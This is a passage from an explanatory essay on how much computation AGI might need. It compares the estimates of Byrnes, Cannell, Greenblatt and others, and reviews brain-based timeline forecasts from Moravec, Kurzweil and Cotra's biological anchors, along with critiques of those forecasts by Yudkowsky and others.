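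He gives a 75% chance that a single RTX 4090 could run an AGI with John von Neumann's scientific ability at human speed, and an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster.

Both figures are for a mature AGI, three years after the method becomes widely known. Byrnes would allow more time if the method stayed secret and few people worked on it. His main doubt about the figures is that researchers might miss a principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, make up for it with brute force, and still not have found it three years later. The first AGI and its early successors would then be extremely wasteful.

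He thinks it possible, but less likely, that researchers will find an overcomplicated method that works because of one small part. This happened with attention in language models. Researchers had combined it with other components for years before "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017 and showed that most of those components were unnecessary.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI to need much more hardware. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast from 108 of them was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after the first demonstration, equivalent to 3,750 RTX 4090s. Byrnes suspects that the difference comes partly from the definition of AGI, because the Metaculus question requires much less than von Neumann's ability, and a huge language model might meet that definition by brute force. If so, the easier definition leads to a higher hardware estimate because developers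 could meet it sooner with an inefficient method.

### Why even the first AGI might be cheap

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes extends the claim to the first AGI and to its training. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across its surface, and it is simple enough for the genome to describe.
2. With that algorithm, people invented farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design.
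3. Language models lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and their developers make up for it with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.
4. Once researchers have a version of the algorithm that does anything impressive, they will need very little extra work to reach AGI and then superintelligence.

He concludes that the first AGI will need about one gaming GPU, both to run at human speed and to learn from scratch. Steps 1 and 2 make it plausible that AGI can be built with little compute, but the first version could still need a lot. His conclusion about the first AGI therefore depends on step 4.

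Byrnes expects the training to take a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. He cites Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which puts his own estimate at 2 × 10²² FLOP, or about 1/50,000 of GPT-6 Astra's training. An RTX 4090 running at 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s would take eight years, so one card is enough only if the method needs several times less computation or can use the card's faster, less precise arithmetic. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s at their peak would take 23 days, which is consistent with his estimate of the computation needed.

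For step 4, he guesses that researchers will need 0 to 30 person-years, and at most about two years of clock time, to get from a method that seems irrelevant to AGI to a superintelligence. By his reading, the scenario *AI 2027* puts the same progress at millions of person-years.

Byrnes expects such a short path because of how the two kinds of system learn. Language models became useful early by imitating what people write, which left much room for improvement. A brain-like system would have to start from nothing, so by the time it could do anything that language models couldn't, most of the work would be done. He compares it with AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach a skilled player's level and very little more to go far beyond it.

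He also expects researchers to remove most of the waste while the method is still obscure. They would rather spend a few months making the program faster and then train it in weeks than wait a year for a training run. If that is right, a wasteful version would exist but would be too weak for anyone to call it AGI.

### The wasteful version that comes before it

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes that a weaker version of the new method would come first and would probably be viable only at a massive scale. Developers might combine it with language models, which would make progress smoother. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He thinks researchers will take a while to get from a method that needs 1,000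 times the computation of a human lifetime to one that needs no more than a person does.

Greenblatt also thinks that AlphaZero is a weaker example than Byrnes suggests. He measures skill in standard deviations from the average. From published training curves for Go, he estimates that each tenfold increase in computation added 2 to 4 standard deviations, so going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AGI, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase at the level of top human experts. If that rate held for the whole improvement from skilled to strongly superhuman, which he puts at 5.5 standard deviations, it would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation. Developers would have to buy that computation or find better methods, and either could take years.

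Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations that were each useful on their own, because evolution keeps a change only if it helps at once. If there were twenty, researchers who had found only some of them might have an AGI that was extremely expensive to run or only as capable as an unskilled person.

A reply to this compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed steam engines gradually from cruder machines that worked, but a piece-by-piece copy of a modern one may not run until the last piece is in place. Similarly, a copy of the brain could fail to work until it is complete, even though evolution built the brain in useful steps.

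Byrnes answers that a system without the essential parts wouldn't do anything that language models can't already do, so it would never count as an early AGI. His claim therefore depends on how good language models are when the new method arrives. The better they are, the more a system built with it has to achieve before anyone notices it, and the more efficient it is likely to be by then. But better language models are also more likely to become the first AGI.

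### Would somebody have found it already?

A method that needed a thousandth of the usual computation would be worth a fortune, and companies have spent billions of dollars on AI without finding one. Byrnes associates this objection with Christiano.

Byrnes answers that a simple idea can still be hard to find. Mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a $1 million prize and certain, lasting fame, but a proof may be short. For decades, researchers were also confused about how to infer causes from data, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others worked out an elegant framework.

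The cortex is the best evidence for Byrnes's view. It learns to see, speak, plan and invent, and neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how it works. The simulations based on those theories are toy models with no practical use. A complete theory would let programmers reproduce what the cortex does, so at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that experiments on the scale of a human lifetime have only recently become affordable. They estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP cost about $200,000 in 2025 and expected the price to fall to $30,000 within five years. If hardly anyone could afford to try, earlier failures are weak evidence that no such method exists. But at the same price per FLOP, the 2 × 10²² FLOP that Byrnes expects would cost only about $13,000, which many university groups could have paid. A lower cost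 estimate therefore makes it more surprising that nobody has found the method.

The cortex shows that something remains to be found, but not that anyone will find it before developers reach AGI with existing methods.

### Cannell's forecast for early AGI

Jacob Cannell agrees that AGI will resemble the brain but expects early versions to use more energy than the brain does. He considers the brain about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be, given its power, size and amount of experience. He also observes in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that designs in a new engineering field start far from the point where improving one property means sacrificing another, and then move towards it. Together, these claims imply that early AGI will be less efficient than the brain and will gradually catch up.

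*Brain Efficiency* estimates that running 1,000 agents on 1,000 GPUs would take 1 kilowatt or less per agent. It expects better software and brain-like chips to eventually reduce that to around 10 watts, its figure for the brain. An agent using the full kilowatt would need about 100 times as much power as those later versions, but its electricity would cost only about ten cents an hour.

This is one GPU per agent, the same as Byrnes's estimate. But Byrnes thinks one person with one card could run one AGI, while Cannell thinks even a single agent needs all 1,000 GPUs, because the network doesn't fit into fewer. According to Byrnes, a customer in 2023 could rent eight A100 GPUs for less than $10 an hour, so 1,000 of them would cost about $1,250 an hour. That is $1.25 an hour for each agent if there is work for all of them. If only one is useful, it costs about ten times as much as the $120-an-hour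 engineer in the earlier comparison.

Cannell's figure also depends on knowing how the brain works. Developers who built an AGI without that knowledge could need much more hardware, and many researchers expect the first AGI to be a scaled-up model on a very large cluster. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast allows for this kind of waste by multiplying the brain's lifetime compute by a factor centred on 1,000, because computers might learn less efficiently than brains. Multiplying 10²⁴ FLOP by 1,000 gives 10²⁷ FLOP, about as much computation as GPT-6 Astra's training reportedly used.

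### Scale or a missing idea

The disagreement about the first AGI is mostly about whether existing methods would reach AGI with an affordable amount of computation. If they would, a company with a very large budget will probably build one before anyone finds an efficient method, for the reasons given in the section on wasteful first versions. If they wouldn't, even a large budget won't produce AGI without a new method, and the first AGI will be only as wasteful as that method is when it first works.

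Byrnes doesn't think language models will ever scale to superintelligence, whatever further training or software developers add. His example of what AGI should be able to do is write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Very few individuals could do that, but he allows a group of people or AIs to do it together, and groups of people have done it many times.

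Byrnes traces the limit to imitation. A language model that often sees one phrase follow another in training will tend to write them in the same order, whereas a person who hears something she doesn't understand will say "huh?" and try to work it out. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created their own sign language, but Byrnes doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would ever write grammatically. He therefore expects imitation to take a model quickly to the level of existing human knowledge but not far beyond it.

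Greenblatt objects that developers can combine imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts. They already do this with language models. Such a system could use imitation to get close to human ability and trial and error to go further.

Forecasts of a plateau have not done well so far. *A Bear Case*, written between the releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, predicted that models up to GPT-6 would bring small improvements in quality and "meaningless benchmark jumps". GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 is hard to dismiss as meaningless, because the games test, on a small scale, the ability to figure out new things, which Byrnes considers people's main advantage over language models. But each game is short and has fixed rules, while founding a company takes years of learning in a world that keeps changing, and Astra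 would have to fit all that learning into its written record.

These results make it more likely that scaling will produce the first AGI, and so that the first AGI will take a lot of computation to train. Under a loose enough definition, this has already happened. If Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jensen Huang are right that AGI has arrived, the first AGI was a large language model whose training used hundreds or thousands of times the computation of a human upbringing, at least on estimates of the brain near the middle of Carlsmith's range. It could still use less energy than a person on some tasks. Under Byrnes's higher standard, how efficient the first AGI will be is still an open question.

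The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that needing a new idea wouldn't necessarily delay AGI much. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. By this rule, if the last breakthrough came t years ago, the chance of a comparable one within the next x years is x/(x + t). Alexander dates the Transformer to nine years ago, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. He dates modern deep learning to 16 years ago, which gives about the same chance of an advance as important as that within five years.

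The calculation is rough because it rests on one interval in each case. It also estimates the chance of a breakthrough of a certain size, which may not be the breakthrough AGI needs. Alexander thinks the estimate is too cautious, because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI can increasingly help them.

Alexander's argument also implies that a new method might first reach AGI on 100,000 cards, even if it could eventually run on one. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the computers, so any leading laboratory willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it enough computation to train a model the size of the brain. Alexander expects laboratories to try new methods seriously only when language models stop improving, and he expects progress then to continue at about the same speed.

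Byrnes expects smaller groups to play a larger role. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones. A startup or university group that found a much better method might try to reach human level on the computers it already had, before adapting the program to run on thousands of processors and finding investors to pay for them. How much hardware the first AGI uses could therefore depend partly on who finds the method. A large laboratory may also run a method on far more hardware than the method needs, as DeepMind did in AlphaGo's first professional match.

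### Copies, access and room for improvement

The less computation an AGI needs, the more copies its developer can run. OpenAI reportedly trained Astra on 100,000 GPUs. If each performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, together they perform 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The table shows how many copies of an AGI these GPUs could run, ignoring memory limits.

| Computation for one copy | Copies on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, Byrnes's upper bound for the brain | 1 million |
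| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or one GPU per agent as Cannell estimates | 100,000 |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the Metaculus median | about 330 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 10,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate | 10 |

Ten copies of a first AGI could do valuable research but would hardly affect the supply of labor, whereas a million would be a large workforce as soon as it was finished. Byrnes thinks the world already has enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs running at human speed.

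Energy would eventually limit the number of copies. Cannell writes that the world could support billions of agents at 1 kilowatt each without dramatically increasing power production. Two billion would need 2 terawatts, which is 40% of the world's supply by the figure he gives elsewhere, so his claim seems optimistic for early AGI. At 10 watts each, the same 2 terawatts would run 200 billion agents.

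Efficiency also affects who could build an AGI. If training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as it did for Grok 4, only a few companies and governments can afford it, and regulators can look for their data centres. If it costs $1 million, Cannell's figure, many universities and ordinary businesses could afford it. If ten H100s are enough, Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known. He thinks monitoring large data centres would then help only slightly.

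If a finished AGI is cheap to run, access to it could spread even if training stays expensive. Byrnes expects the parameters of any trained AGI to leak sooner or later. By January 2023, Nvidia had reportedly sold 130,000 RTX 4090s, mostly to people with gaming PCs. If one of these cards can run the AGI, their owners would need only a copy of the parameters, but if it takes thousands of GPUs, anyone who obtained a copy would also need a data centre.

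Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that if the brain is close to the practical limits of hardware, engineers will have used up most of the possible improvements by the time they match it. Progress beyond human level would then be slower. But this applies only to an AGI that is about as efficient as the brain. An AGI that started out 10,000 times less efficient would have room to improve by that factor on the same chips. The developer with ten copies could then run 100,000. Getting there would take four to eight years at the rates in the earlier example, or less if the copies sped up the research.

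If the first AGI were inefficient, people would therefore have some time to react while it was still scarce and expensive. They would have much less time if it were efficient, because its developer could run a great many copies from the start.

An AGI that couldn't become more efficient could still become more capable by using more computation. Byrnes lists several ways to improve on a human mind, including more neurons, higher speed, stronger curiosity and copies that merge what they have learned. If one AGI fits on a single card, a data centre offers 100,000 times as much hardware for a larger or faster one. Engineers could still use more energy under Cannell's argument, which only limits how much more they could get from each joule.

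Some people have argued for developing AGI sooner because the number of chips is growing. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that an earlier AGI would probably lead to a slower transition, because it would have less spare hardware to spread to. The argument makes sense if each copy needs a large cluster, but Byrnes replies that if one gaming card is enough, the world long ago passed the point where scarce hardware would slow the spread.

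## What brain comparisons can and cannot predict about AGI

Since the 1980s, forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computation to predict when AGI will arrive. Many of their hardware predictions were good. But computers reached one estimate after another without becoming AGI, because the estimates leave out how long people will take to find the software.

### How a brain estimate becomes a date

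A forecast of this kind combines estimates of how much computation an AGI needs, what computation will cost each year, and how much somebody will pay for it. The predicted date is the first year when the needed computation costs no more than the budget.

Suppose an AGI needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Ten of Nvidia's V100 chips, released in 2017, can do that much arithmetic, so anyone with $100,000 could have bought enough that year. Someone with $1,000 would have to wait for the price to fall 100-fold, which takes about 17 years if it halves every 2.5 years. The same brain estimate therefore gives a date of 2017 or 2034, depending on the budget.

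Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing speed by scaling up from the retina, and he made two forecasts that assumed different hardware budgets. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* put the brain at 10¹³ operations per second and predicted strong AI around 2010, when a supercomputer would reach that speed. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec raised his estimate to 10¹⁴ and predicted that cheap machines would have the required hardware in the 2020s.

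Moravec based his forecast on cheap machines because he thought AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. The best supercomputers of 1998 were only about 30 times too slow by his estimate, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, as he noted in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. In a written debate with him (Moravec and Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked which computers mattered. Hanson suggested that if progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, one could speed it up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Language models later came from companies that put enormous amounts of computation into a few projects, so the price of a personal computer was a poor guide to when AI would advance.

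The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that matching the brain takes 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and that $1,000 would buy this much computing power in 2023. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used a figure of 10¹⁶ and expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. This allowed several years after the hardware became available for people to work out the software by studying the brain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) also started from the brain's processing power and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

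These forecasts all counted the computation a finished mind uses as it thinks and left out the computation needed to train it. Yudkowsky points out that this omission didn't look like an obvious mistake in 1988, as it does now. At that time, programmers wrote a chess program and ran it, and neural networks with more than a few layers didn't train properly. Few people expected AI to need a separate training phase that used millions of times more computation than answering a question.

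### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy used training cost instead. It forecast when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People often treat this as a forecast for AGI, which is a different standard.

Nobody knew how much training such a model would take, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The table lists them as Epoch AI summarized them in 2022. All the figures are based on 2020 algorithms.

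| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
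| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The lifetime anchor is well above the 10²⁴ FLOP of lifetime compute implied by Carlsmith's central estimate. Cotra doubted that engineers' first learning machines would be as efficient as those produced by evolution. If they were, the computation used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, would alone have given it a substantial chance of being transformative, but it wasn't.

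For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any time, and that the average one did as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm. The total is so large that it is useful mainly as an extreme case.

The three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight. They assume a network that does about as much computation per second of experience as the brain. Its training cost is then

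FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The middle term is the horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped. The effect is clear immediately if the model predicts the next word, but might take years to appear if the model is learning to run companies. According to Yudkowsky's essay, Cotra's figures were about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and 10¹³ examples. With a horizon of nine hours, near the middle of the medium range on a logarithmic scale, the product is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, within a factor of ten of her median for that anchor. The horizon could be anywhere from one second to a billion seconds, and Cotra considered it her largest source of uncertainty.

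To estimate when transformative AI would arrive, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and rounded her median to 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that shared the report, she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux".

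In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. Her main reason was that AI might transform the world once it could automate most AI research, even if it could not yet do every kind of science. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

### When computers reached these levels

Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. Supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations per second by 2002, years ahead of his schedule. In 2022, one RTX 4090 graphics card, with a list price of $1,599, could perform 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, close to his later estimate. Kurzweil was too optimistic. At that card's price, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, 1/400 of what he had predicted for 2023. Counting the card's faster, less precise arithmetic would narrow the gap but not close it.

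The date when "affordable" hardware reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s depends on the budget. The Roadrunner supercomputer reached that speed in 2008. In 2022, enough RTX 4090s to match it cost about $20,000, and a single H100, released that year, reached it in 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a 2025 computer for robots, reaches it in 4-bit arithmetic, and its developer kit cost about $3,500.

| Milestone | Reached | AI at the time |
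|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer at 10¹³ FLOP/s | By 2002 | Had beaten the world chess champion, but lost to amateurs at Go |
| Supercomputer at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2008 | AlexNet was still four years away |
| Training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the central estimate of lifetime compute | By 2022 | Wrote fluent text with frequent errors |
| One GPU at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2022 | ChatGPT appeared |
| Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the high estimate of lifetime compute | By 2025 | Could do some programming tasks that take people an hour or more |
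| Training run of about 10²⁷ FLOP | 2026 | Some people called GPT-6 Astra an AGI and others disagreed |

In the first two rows, the hardware for running a mind existed when hardly anything resembling a mind had been built. The forecasts based on how much compute a mind needs to run were therefore wrong about AGI, even where they were right about computers.

Training computation fits the history better. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and Google trained PaLM with 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022. Models became broadly useful during the years when training runs passed the brain's lifetime compute. This could be a coincidence, because Carlsmith's range for the brain puts lifetime compute anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, and many breakthroughs would have fallen within a range that wide. The models also learned from thousands of times more text than a person reads, so it is hard to argue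 that they succeeded because their training matched a human upbringing.

Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since then, Astra's 10²⁷ FLOP are equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in her table. That is more than her lifetime anchor but less than a hundredth of her short-horizon anchor. Yet models already complete tasks that take people hours. A task's length isn't the same as Cotra's horizon, since a model can learn many long tasks from feedback on their short steps, but the models' performance is still some evidence that her neural-network anchors were too high.

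### Where Cotra's date went wrong

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that most of Cotra's model held up and that one input caused most of the error. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's later data indicated a threefold annual improvement. Cotra had based her figure mainly on a study of how much compute developers needed to match AlexNet, then lowered it because she suspected that progress on narrow benchmarks overstates progress on a transformative task. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

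The analyst John Crox compared the forecasts with what happened between 2020 and 2025. Cotra had expected "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Crox then put the new rates into a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which builds on Cotra's and lets AI speed up its own development. This moved the model's median from 2043 to 2030.

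Steven Byrnes's estimate for learning algorithms alone is also about 30% a year (see the section on wasteful first versions). So whether Cotra was wrong about algorithms depends on what counts as an algorithm. A broad definition that includes better training text suits her purpose better, because reducing computation that way saves a developer just as much money. But the threefold figure is uncertain too, and nobody has shown that it applies to the abilities still missing for AGI.

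### Moving the brain estimate by a factor of 100

The time that growth takes to make up for a higher estimate is

years = log(factor) ÷ log(growth per year)

If the brain needs 100 times more computation than a forecaster assumed, the forecast date for AGI becomes later, by the same amount that it would become earlier if the brain needed 100 times less.

| What grows | Growth per year | Shift in the date |
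|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar, doubling every 2.5 years | 1.3 times | 17 years |
| Computation per dollar, doubling every 18 months | 1.6 times | 10 years |
| Effective compute, as Cotra expected | 3.6 times | 3.6 years |
| Training compute of leading language models since 2020 | 5 times | 2.9 years |
| Effective compute, 2020 to 2025 | 10.7 times | 1.9 years |

The brain estimate mattered a great deal to Moravec and Kurzweil because they relied on falling prices. If available computing power doubles every 2.5 years, the two ends of Carlsmith's range are reached 33 years apart. At the pace of 2020 to 2025, they are reached less than four years apart, so settling the brain estimate would not change the date by much.

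An error in the growth rate then shifts the predicted date more than an error in the brain estimate does. The gap between GPT-3 and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is a factor of about 3 × 10¹¹. Closing it takes 21 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 11 years at 10.7-fold, which gives dates of 2041 and 2031. (Cotra's own date was later because she expected growth to slow after 2025.) A hundredfold change in the brain estimate would move the date by far less than these nine or ten years at either growth rate.

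Fast growth can't continue for long if it depends on companies spending several times more each year. Once spending levels off, the predicted date of AGI again becomes more sensitive to the brain estimate, so uncertainty about the brain matters mainly to people who expect AGI after that.

Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, has said that he once put his own estimates into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), his main change was to drop the biological anchors and use his own estimate of the computation AGI needs. Cotra's spreadsheet can therefore produce dates twenty years apart, depending on the inputs.

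### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks brain comparisons are worthless for predicting when AGI will arrive, even with better inputs. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argues that the date depends on how much computation is available and how much is required, which falls as people learn more about building minds. AGI arrives when the requirement drops below the available computation, but forecasters can chart only the available computation. Measuring the brain gives them a single data point about the requirement, and it comes from natural selection, which builds minds very differently from people.

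Yudkowsky points out that nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently. He argues that they also use computation too differently for such a prediction, and that people find the computation comparison more convincing only because they know less about it.

One difference he describes is that neurons are slow and work in parallel, while a processor performs billions of steps in sequence. A machine that can do a thousand steps in sequence can imitate a thousand simple devices working at once, but those devices often can't imitate the machine, because many calculations need the previous result. A brain may therefore use an enormous number of operations for something a processor could do in a few, so its total is probably more than the best possible AGI needs, though not necessarily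 more than the first one will need.

The comparison with watts is unfair in one respect. A computer that reproduced all the signals that matter in a brain would do what the brain does, and Carlsmith tried to estimate how much arithmetic that would take. No similar argument leads from 20 watts of electricity to a mind. A count of computation is therefore some evidence about which machines would be adequate, but Yudkowsky is right that it doesn't give a date for AGI.

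Cotra's defenders mostly reply that she wasn't trying to predict the exact year. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky distinguishes between bounding the date of AGI and pinpointing it. Training one giant network is a brute-force approach, so the year it becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on that date. If someone finds a cheaper method, AGI comes sooner.

Yudkowsky answers that this is an upper limit only if the brute-force approach would work. In 2021, he suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving at around the level he expected of GPT-4. Models have since gone well past GPT-4, but developers also added reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning, so his exact claim remains untested. He also conceded that he couldn't call Cotra's estimate both meaningless and too high on the same grounds. He then claimed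 separately that the method reveals very little and that his own view of AI implied an earlier date.

Events so far have favored Yudkowsky on when AGI will arrive. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander noted that Yudkowsky had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. But Yudkowsky's record is mixed. As a teenager in 1999, he predicted superhuman AI for 2020, which he mentions in his essay. He also cites Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast fits the joke, with a median of 2050.

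Alexander and a critic disagree about what the six years since Cotra's report show about its method. Alexander thinks that progress came from more computation and steady improvements, as Cotra assumed, and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that giving models more computation at inference was such a paradigm, because it let them improve without correspondingly larger training runs. A commenter there objects that the extra inference soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. Toby Ord's figures for agents support this objection for long tasks, though prices have fallen since.

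The same essay questions Cotra's use of an average. Multiplying five guesses that are each off by a factor of two in a random direction typically gives a result off by only a factor of four or five, because the errors partly cancel. This cancellation doesn't help if one of the guesses measures the wrong thing. If nematodes have no bearing on how engineers will build AGI, giving them a 10% weight doesn't make the average more reliable. Alexander had argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. In the essay's view, if a method produces an anchor like the nematodes, there is reason to doubt its other anchors too. Alexander's point shows that the nematodes did little harm, but not that the brain-sized network was the right thing to measure.

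### Birds, airplanes and missing software

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) argues that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that AGI is hard to build, because engineers can use brute force instead of matching evolution's refined designs. Kokotajlo is responding to people who think AGI must be a long way off because the brain is complicated, mysterious and efficient. In 1900, people could have made the same argument about flight, since birds were complicated, nobody fully understood how they flew, and they used energy far better than any early airplane did. People still learned to fly within a few years, once engines were powerful enough for their weight.

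This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine must match the brain's efficiency to match its abilities, but it is weaker support for an early date for AGI. Flight required a powerful enough engine, but the engine alone was not sufficient. In December 1903, Samuel Langley tested an airplane with an engine of about 52 horsepower, more than four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. The airplane fell into the Potomac River nine days before they flew. The Wrights had less power, but they had worked out how to control an aircraft in the air.

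Carlsmith gives a similar warning about his own estimate. A computer that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may be powerful enough to do what the brain does, but somebody still has to create or train the program, which could be very hard. In chess, a home computer from 1994 could have played at Kasparov's level with a program written 22 years later, in 2016. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by using far more computation. Even with a perfect estimate of the computation chess requires, nobody could have predicted from it when a machine would become champion.

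Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought the computers of his day were already fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec disagreed because his computer in the early 1970s was far too slow for even simple real-time vision. He was right about vision, but Byrnes now holds a view close to McCarthy's about computers that are many millions of times faster.

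Jacob Cannell ties the date to hardware more closely than either of them. He considers the brain close to the practical limits of efficiency, so he expects AGI to arrive soon after brain-scale hardware becomes cheap, and he gives about a 75% chance of it by 2032. By his own figures, however, a laboratory that understood the rest of how the brain works could already train a brain-sized model for about $1 million, an amount many laboratories have. Most of the time he allows before 2032 is therefore for finding the software, and his estimate of the brain's efficiency doesn't indicate how long that will take.

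Cheap hardware could still make the search faster. When a training run costs $1 million instead of $1 billion, many more groups can test their ideas, and each group can test more of them. This is a sensible reason to expect progress after hardware becomes affordable, and it is close to Moravec's original argument. Using it to predict a date would also require knowing how many ideas researchers will need to try.

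### Limits on cost

Brain comparisons are most useful against the claim that AGI would need an impossible amount of computation. Carlsmith gives a less than 10% chance that performing the brain's tasks requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. The 100,000 GPUs that OpenAI reportedly used to train Astra could supply about a tenth of that, if each performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At the central estimate, one GPU would be enough. Anyone who claims that no feasible computer could do what a brain does has to explain why the brain needs much more computation than these estimates, or why a computer couldn't use the brain's methods.

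The comparison also gives a rough limit on what AGI has to cost to run once the software exists. An A100, the GPU that Byrnes priced at about $1.25 an hour in 2023, performs roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16 bits. At that price, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs about $4 an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. The low end of Carlsmith's range costs four cents an hour and the high end about $400. Memory could raise these costs considerably if Cannell is right about how much the brain stores. These figures are for a mature AGI, and the first could be far more expensive.

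A total in FLOP can't show which design will work. A Transformer and an LSTM can use the same amount of computation and produce very different results, and a researcher in 2016 couldn't have used the brain's total to determine that the Transformer was the better choice. Even experts who study the designs often guess wrong. In 2021, Yudkowsky gave mixture-of-experts networks as an example of a technique he didn't expect to go anywhere, but many models now use it, including Mistral Large 3.

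### What forecasters use in 2026

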